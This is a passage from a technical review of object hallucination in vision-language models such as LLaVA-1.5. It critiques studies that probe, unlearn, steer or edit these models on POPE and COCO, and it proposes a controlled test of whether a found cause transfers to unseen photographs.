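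The correct answer was "no" for all 177 images, so a probe that outputs "no" for any unusual image would get a perfect score. The probes' training images had no black patches, and we can't tell from this test how a patch affects their output. A simple control would be to put the patch on an empty part of a photograph and leave the dog visible. If the probes still detected the dog, the patch alone wouldn't explain their success.

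The comparison with the output head is also flawed because each probe reads an average over many positions, while the head reads only the vector at the last one. No attention follows the last layer to move information between positions, so anything still held at the image positions can't affect the answer. The fall from 94.9% to 80.8% therefore doesn't measure what the head loses. Measuring that would require a probe on the single vector the head receives.

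Even that probe wouldn't prove that the head is at fault. The margin between "yes" and "no" is

$$M = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h$$

where *h* is the last vector after normalisation and the two *w*'s are the head's weights for the two words. The head is thus a linear classifier itself. Suppose *h* contains one number for what is visible, −1.0 when the dog is covered, and another for what the scene suggests, +1.4 in a park. If the head adds them, the margin is +0.4 and the model answers "yes". A probe that reads only the first number answers "no". Halving the head's weight on the second number would correct the model, since −1.0 + 0.7 = −0.3. Making an earlier layer write half as much of that number would do the same. So a repair at the head can work even if the fault is elsewhere.

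The head also applies the same weights to every image. If a model reports a dog behind one patch but not behind another, the head must have received different vectors for the two images. The output head can therefore be at most part of the reason a particular scene triggers a hallucination.

Dogs may also be a poor choice of object. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 80.8% of the covered dogs but only 49% of the covered objects in POPEv2, so most of the errors to explain involve other categories. In a captioning example from Li, Zhou and colleagues, the photograph shows a remote, a bed and a person, and the words "TV" and "laptop" get higher logits than less closely related objects. This looks like a learned association, but the logits depend on the vector as much as on the head.

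Jing and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion by testing each part alone. They rule out the language model as a cause because it answers POPE almost perfectly when it gets a written list of the objects instead of the image. But a complete list leaves nothing to guess, so the test omits the difficult case, where the scene suggests an object but the evidence for it is weak. DASH-B scores also vary a lot between LLaVA-NeXT models that have the same encoder and different language models.

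The encoder, CLIP, was tested with sentences such as "There is a chair in the image". Each photograph had one sentence about an object in it and one about an absent object. CLIP's accuracy was 83% on POPE's random objects, 87% on the popular ones and 86% on the adversarial ones. Yet LLaVA-13B scores 91% on the random split using CLIP's vectors, so the vectors contain more information than CLIP uses when it matches images to sentences. Unexpectedly, CLIP was least accurate on the random objects, which are normally the easiest, possibly because the sample was small.

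Jing and colleagues' case against the projector is weak too. On ImageNet and two collections of tiny pictures, moving linear classifiers from before the projector to after it reduced their accuracy by less than 2%. Jing and colleagues blame the projector because its output has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with a matching caption's vectors. But training the projector to raise this similarity lowered accuracy on adversarial POPE from 85.1% to between 84.3% and 84.6%. If poor alignment caused much of the hallucination, correcting it should have helped. Jing and colleagues themselves suggest that object hallucination may have little to do with alignment.

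### What retraining the output head changed

Obliviate, the unlearning method of Li, Zhou and colleagues, changes only the output head, about 2% of the model's parameters. From the captions that the model wrote for its own training images, the researchers extract the phrases that contain hallucinated objects. They train the head to make these phrases less likely, while ordinary training on correct text preserves its other abilities:

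$$L = -\log P(\text{correct text}) + \alpha \log P(\text{hallucinated phrases})$$

The table shows POPEv2 results before and after. Recall after the change comes from the published share of "yes" answers.

| Model | TNR | Recall | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% → 70.4% | 94.4% → 91.6% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
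| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 2.5 → 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 2.0 → 2.3 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's false positives fall from 255 to 79, but it also misses 67 more objects. Most of the improvement comes from the model saying "yes" less readily. With that change alone, and *d'* still at 1.7, its TNR would have risen to about 81%. The larger Qwen2-VL models get better at distinguishing images with the object from images without it, but the LLaVA-NeXT models don't.

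In a smaller run, with 2,000 hallucinated captions instead of 12,000, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached a TNR of 82.2% with a recall of about 91%, for a *d'* of 2.3. It isn't clear why less data worked better, but everything before the head stayed frozen, so the improvement must come from information that was already in the last vector. This is stronger evidence than the probes gave that the original head makes poor use of its input, though it still doesn't show where the bias began.

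Li, Zhou and colleagues also applied the same unlearning to all the parameters of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Its F1 on POPEv2 fell from 81.9% to 80.4%, whereas retraining the head alone raised it to 83.4%. They attribute the drop to unlearning in every layer, which disrupts how the model generates text. If so, the head is a safer place for a repair, but the comparison is weak evidence that the cause lies there.

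Obliviate's training captions come from LLaVA-150K, which uses COCO photographs. If the 12,000 captions are spread evenly over train2017, about 50 of POPEv2's 500 photographs were also in the unlearning data. The only substantial check on object hallucination outside COCO is MMHal-Bench. The share of replies with a hallucination fell there for all seven models tested, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points, or about 2 to 8 of the 96 questions. The consistent direction is encouraging, but 96 questions are too few to show whether the head has the same effect on unseen photographs as on COCO. The effect on captions is also smaller in stronger models. In a CHAIR-style test, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 46.7% to 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 15.4% to 15.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

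### Four other repairs on the same POPE split

The other studies all tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split, so their repairs are somewhat comparable. The recall, TNR and *d'* values come partly from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Repair | Accuracy | Recall | TNR | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling attention heads | 83.5% → 84.3% | 76.7% → 79.5% | 90.3% → 89.1% | 2.03 → 2.06 |
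| Removing directions | 78.0% → 79.4% | 89.4% → 87.1% | 66.5% → 71.7% | 1.68 → 1.71 |
| Adding a steering vector | 76.0% → 84.5% | 77.0% → 77.3% | 75.1% → 91.7% | 1.42 → 2.14 |
| Retraining the encoder | 85.1% → 85.9% | 77.4% → 78.2% | 92.9% → 93.5% | 2.22 → 2.30 |

The same unmodified model's starting accuracy varies from 76.0% to 85.1%, a spread larger than the effect of any repair. Differences in the prompt, the choice of images or the way the model picks its words could all contribute. Accuracy with the steering vector is slightly below what Jing and colleagues measured with no repair, so much of the vector's apparent gain may come from a low baseline.

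The closest thing to a published transfer test is Wang and colleagues' experiment with attention heads. They identified the heads using 12,647 GQA questions, then amplified the helpful ones by up to a factor of two and reduced the harmful ones, some to zero, while LLaVA-1.5 answered POPE. Heads chosen with a fifth of POPE's own questions reached 83.8% on this split, and the GQA heads did slightly better, which is some evidence that the heads have a general effect.

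However, the higher accuracy comes entirely from finding more of the objects that are present. TNR falls by about one point on both the adversarial and the popular splits, so LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates slightly more than before. The published F1 scores don't quite fit the accuracies, but they lead to the same conclusion. Three of the harmful heads, in layers 29, 30 and 31, recur across questions about objects, attributes and relations. These heads may push the model towards "no" in general, in which case weakening them would produce more "yes" answers, both right and wrong. Measuring their effect on a blank image would test that.

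Wang and colleagues describe POPE as out-of-distribution, but half of GQA's photographs are also in COCO. Few of POPE's photographs can have been used in the search for heads. About 207 of them are in Visual Genome, and even if all 12,647 questions were about different photographs, the search would include only about two dozen of POPE's. The heads therefore weren't fitted to POPE's photographs, but results on POPE can't show what the heads do in unfamiliar ones. The researchers also included a comparison with random heads for GQA but not for POPE.

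Yang and colleagues look for directions instead of heads. They give the model an image with a true caption and then the same image with a false caption, which GPT-3.5 made by altering the true one. At each layer from 16 to 32, they subtract the average activations of the true caption from those of the false one and collect the differences for many images in a matrix *E*. They then calculate the few directions that account for most of the differences and remove them from the layer's MLP weights:

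$$E = U\Sigma V^{\top} \qquad W_{\text{new}} = (I - V_k V_k^{\top})\,W$$

Here *V*ₖ holds the top *k* directions, with *k* = 4 for LLaVA-1.5. The share of its captions with a hallucination fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on COCO validation photographs. It was 20.2% with two directions and 17.8% with eight. Yang and colleagues chose *k* using CHAIR, and if they used the same images for the final score, that score is somewhat too good.

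On POPE, removing the directions mostly makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" less often, since its *d'* barely changes. mPLUG-Owl2 improves slightly on both kinds of question, and its *d'* rises from 1.4 to 1.5. The words closest to the removed directions include "background", "nearby", "another" and "left". Captions use these words to introduce another object, so the edit may work by making the model less likely to add objects to its description. If so, the edit could transfer well to new images without explaining why the model adds a particular object.

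The calculation also doesn't depend on which caption in a pair is false, because swapping the two captions changes the sign of one row of *E* but leaves the directions in *V* the same. The paired captions therefore differ along these directions, but the difference may have nothing to do with truth. A useful control would be to repeat the calculation with pairs of true captions that mention different objects. If removing the resulting directions reduced hallucination just as much, the original directions wouldn't be specific to hallucination.

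As a check, Yang and colleagues compare activations before and after the edit for 100 corrected captions. The changes align with the removed directions about ten times as much as random vectors do. But the edit works by removing those directions, so almost any choice of directions would probably give this result.

Outside COCO, GPT-4V judged LLaVA-1.5's general image descriptions on LLaVA-Bench. The model's accuracy rating rose from 5.9 to 6.5 out of 10 after editing, on only 24 images. In one, a painting of a dog dressed as the Mona Lisa, the original model reported a dining table, chairs, a bowl and a clock, while the edited model described mountains and a river. All four invented objects are COCO categories, so in this case the original model seems to have applied COCO-like associations to a picture that looks nothing like a COCO photograph.

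### What happens on other photographs

Shi and colleagues optimise their steering vector on a single image. To choose it, they have the model write several captions for each of many images, score the captions with CHAIR and pick the image whose scores vary most. They don't name the source of the chosen image, which shows giraffes on a hillside, but it is probably COCO because CHAIR needs object labels. They then adjust the vector to make a good caption of this image more likely and a bad one less likely, and add it to the image positions of one layer whenever the model runs.

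The vector comes from one image of giraffes, yet it reduces the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination from 53.0% to 28.8% on COCO, which includes photographs of kitchens and streets. This suggests that the vector changes something general, such as how readily the model adds objects.

In the yes/no results, its effect depends on the test. The table gives the true negative rate (TNR), calculated from the published accuracy and F1, on POPE's questions for two sets of images.

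| Split | COCO photographs | GQA photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% → 98% | 88% → 93% |
| Popular | 83% → 96% | 77% → 76% |
| Adversarial | 75% → 92% | 71% → 69% |

On COCO, the vector removes two thirds of the adversarial false positives and leaves recall at 77%. On GQA, it slightly increases these false positives, and recall rises from 79% to about 85%. Average accuracy on GQA rises by 3.2 points, so readers of a paper that reported only this average would wrongly conclude that the vector still reduces hallucination there, but by less than on COCO.

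Results on the A-OKVQA version of POPE are evidence against the idea that the vector depends on COCO's photographs. All its pictures come from COCO, yet TNR on its popular split rises by only three points, compared with 12 on the original. The weak COCO baseline or different settings between runs could explain part of the difference. (The adversarial scores for A-OKVQA imply a recall 11 points lower than on the other splits, although all three should share the same "yes" questions, so they probably contain a mistake.) Shi and colleagues also warn that the optimisation can overfit on yes/no tasks and leave the model always giving the same answer. On Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, accuracy on POPE rises only from 89.0% to 90.0%.

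In the clearest test outside COCO, Jing and colleagues also evaluated two of their repairs on POPE-NoCaps. One fine-tunes CLIP on captions in which GPT-4 inserted or removed objects. The other trains the whole model to describe particular regions of an image.

| Repair | False positives, COCO | False positives, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 24.9% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 6.5% | 23.0% |
| Training on regions | 6.8% | 22.9% |

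These are again adversarial questions, with the rates calculated from accuracy and F1. Fine-tuning CLIP has about the same relative effect on both datasets, removing 9% of the false positives on COCO and 8% on NoCaps. Some objects that NoCaps labels as absent are probably in the pictures, but an encoder that detects more objects would add false positives of this kind, so label errors are unlikely to have produced the gain. The effect is small enough that it could be due to chance, especially on COCO, where it amounts to about ten questions if the split has its usual 1,500 "no" questions. Because fine-tuning retrains the whole encoder, the result doesn't identify a particular cause inside it.

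Detectors of hallucination have been on more datasets than most repairs, since they only need to read activations. Jiang and other researchers had used the logit lens to look for an object's name at the image positions. Lai and colleagues look at the positions of the instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail", and take the highest probability that any of them gives to the object's name:

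$$S(o) = \max_j P_j(o)$$

On COCO, this score separates real from hallucinated objects better than the same score at the image positions, by at least 8 AUC points in every model compared. The paper then combines this score with other signals and evaluates the resulting detector on both COCO and Objects365.

Like a probe, such a detector can't show that its signal causes the hallucination. It can also fail to transfer even when its AUC stays high, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose real objects score around 0.6 and hallucinated ones around 0.3 on COCO, but 0.3 and 0.1 on new photographs. The AUC could be equally high for both sets, but a threshold of 0.45 chosen on COCO would label most real objects in the new photographs as hallucinations. A fair comparison would keep the layer, weights and threshold from COCO and report the error rate on the new images.

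### How to test whether a cause transfers

A sound test starts with three groups of photographs that show the same objects in similar scenes:

- Photographs that the researchers have found in the model's training files.
- Photographs from the same source and years that aren't in those files, such as val2017 images that are also absent from Visual Genome.
- Photographs taken after the developers released the model's weights.

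The middle group, the old unseen photographs, is important because new photographs differ from COCO's in other ways besides being unseen. If a cause holds for the old unseen photographs but fails for the new ones, memory of particular images can't be the reason. The new photographs are still needed because it may be impossible to rule out that the vision encoder trained on some of the old ones.

The researchers ask the same questions, in the same words, about all three groups. Two people check every false positive against the photograph and discard any that are wrong or debatable. They shouldn't know which group a photograph belongs to, since they might otherwise judge the groups differently.

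The researchers search for a component using only half of the seen photographs, then fix the head, layer, direction and strength. They measure the component's effect on the other half and compare that with its effect on the unseen photographs. The best component from a search over 1,024 heads will usually look weaker on any new data, so comparing the unseen photographs with the search half would make this drop look like a failure to transfer.

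To measure the effect, the researchers disable the component and record the change in margin, from *M* to *M'*. They do this for the false positives and for objects that are present and have similar margins, then subtract:

$$D = \text{mean}(M - M')_{\text{false positives}} - \text{mean}(M - M')_{\text{present objects}}$$

If the component only makes the model more likely to say "yes", both margins should fall by about the same amount, leaving *D* near zero. None of the papers proposing the repairs above reports this measurement.

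The same calculation for random components gives a baseline. It matters here because the researchers chose the false positives for their high margins, and almost any disturbance can push such cases back towards "no". Rewording the question alone corrected more than a quarter of PaliGemma-3B's errors in the DASH study. The specific effect and the share of it that transfers are

$$C = D_{\text{component}} - D_{\text{random}} \qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{unseen}}}{C_{\text{seen}}}$$

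For example, on the held-out seen photographs, disabling a head might lower the margin by 1.2 for false positives and by 0.3 for present objects, which gives a *D* of 0.9. If disabling random heads gives an average *D* of 0.1, then *C* is 0.8. If disabling the same head on unseen photographs lowers the margins by 0.8 and 0.3, and the average for random heads is again 0.1, then *C* is 0.4 and half of the effect transfers.

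The random components have to be comparable to the ones being tested. For a head in a 7-billion-parameter model, the other 31 heads in the same layer are a natural choice. For a set of directions, random directions are a weak control, because four of them in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average only a thousandth of a vector's squared length, and removing them changes hardly anything. Directions that account for about as much of the ordinary variation in the activations as the tested ones would be a fairer control.

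Comparing the effect between two groups takes more failures than detecting it in one. For an 80% chance of finding a difference δ, when the effect varies between cases with standard deviation *s*, each group needs

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Each group needs about 63 false positives to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 392 to detect a fifth of one. At Ovis2-8B's error rate on corrected adversarial POPE, with three questions per photograph, collecting that many would take about 280 photographs per group for the larger difference and 1,700 for the smaller. Requiring the same objects in all groups increases the number of photographs needed, as does any correlation between errors on the same photograph.

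### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The effect is similar in all three groups | The cause doesn't depend on having seen the photographs |
| It is weaker in both unseen groups | Memory of particular photographs contributes to it |
| It is weaker only in the new photographs | The cause depends on the kind of photograph, or the encoder had seen the old ones |
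| It disappears on the held-out seen photographs | The search picked the component by chance |
| Random components have the same effect | The model's errors are fragile, and any disturbance corrects them |
| Margins fall equally for present objects | The component controls a general readiness to say "yes" |
| A probe works everywhere, but disabling the component does nothing | The component carries the information without causing the answer |

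A similar effect in all groups would be good evidence for a general cause, but the model could still have learned that cause from COCO. For example, it could have learned from COCO to associate laptops with people at tables, and this association would also affect unseen images. To find out whether the association came from COCO, someone would have to train a copy of the model without COCO.

If the effect is weaker on unseen photographs, the remaining hallucinations there may have another cause. Researchers could look for it by repeating the search on the unseen photographs and testing the result on the seen ones. If the component found on unseen photographs works on both groups, but the one found on seen photographs works only on the seen group, that would suggest a general cause plus an additional one that involves memory. If neither component works on the other group, the researchers should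 first suspect a difference in objects or scenes that they failed to match.

A result can also be inconclusive. If *R* is 0.5 with a 95% interval from 0 to 1, the data fit both complete transfer and no transfer, so the study needs more failures. *R* is particularly unstable when the effect on seen photographs is small, so it's better to report both values of *C* with it.

Wang and colleagues published the layer and number of their main heads, so these would be an easy first case that doesn't require repeating the search. Researchers could test the three harmful heads in layers 29 to 31 of LLaVA-1.5 on new photographs, with the other heads in those layers as controls. They should first check that disabling these three has a specific effect on seen photographs that could transfer, since rescaling V-SEAM's heads didn't reduce false positives even on POPE.
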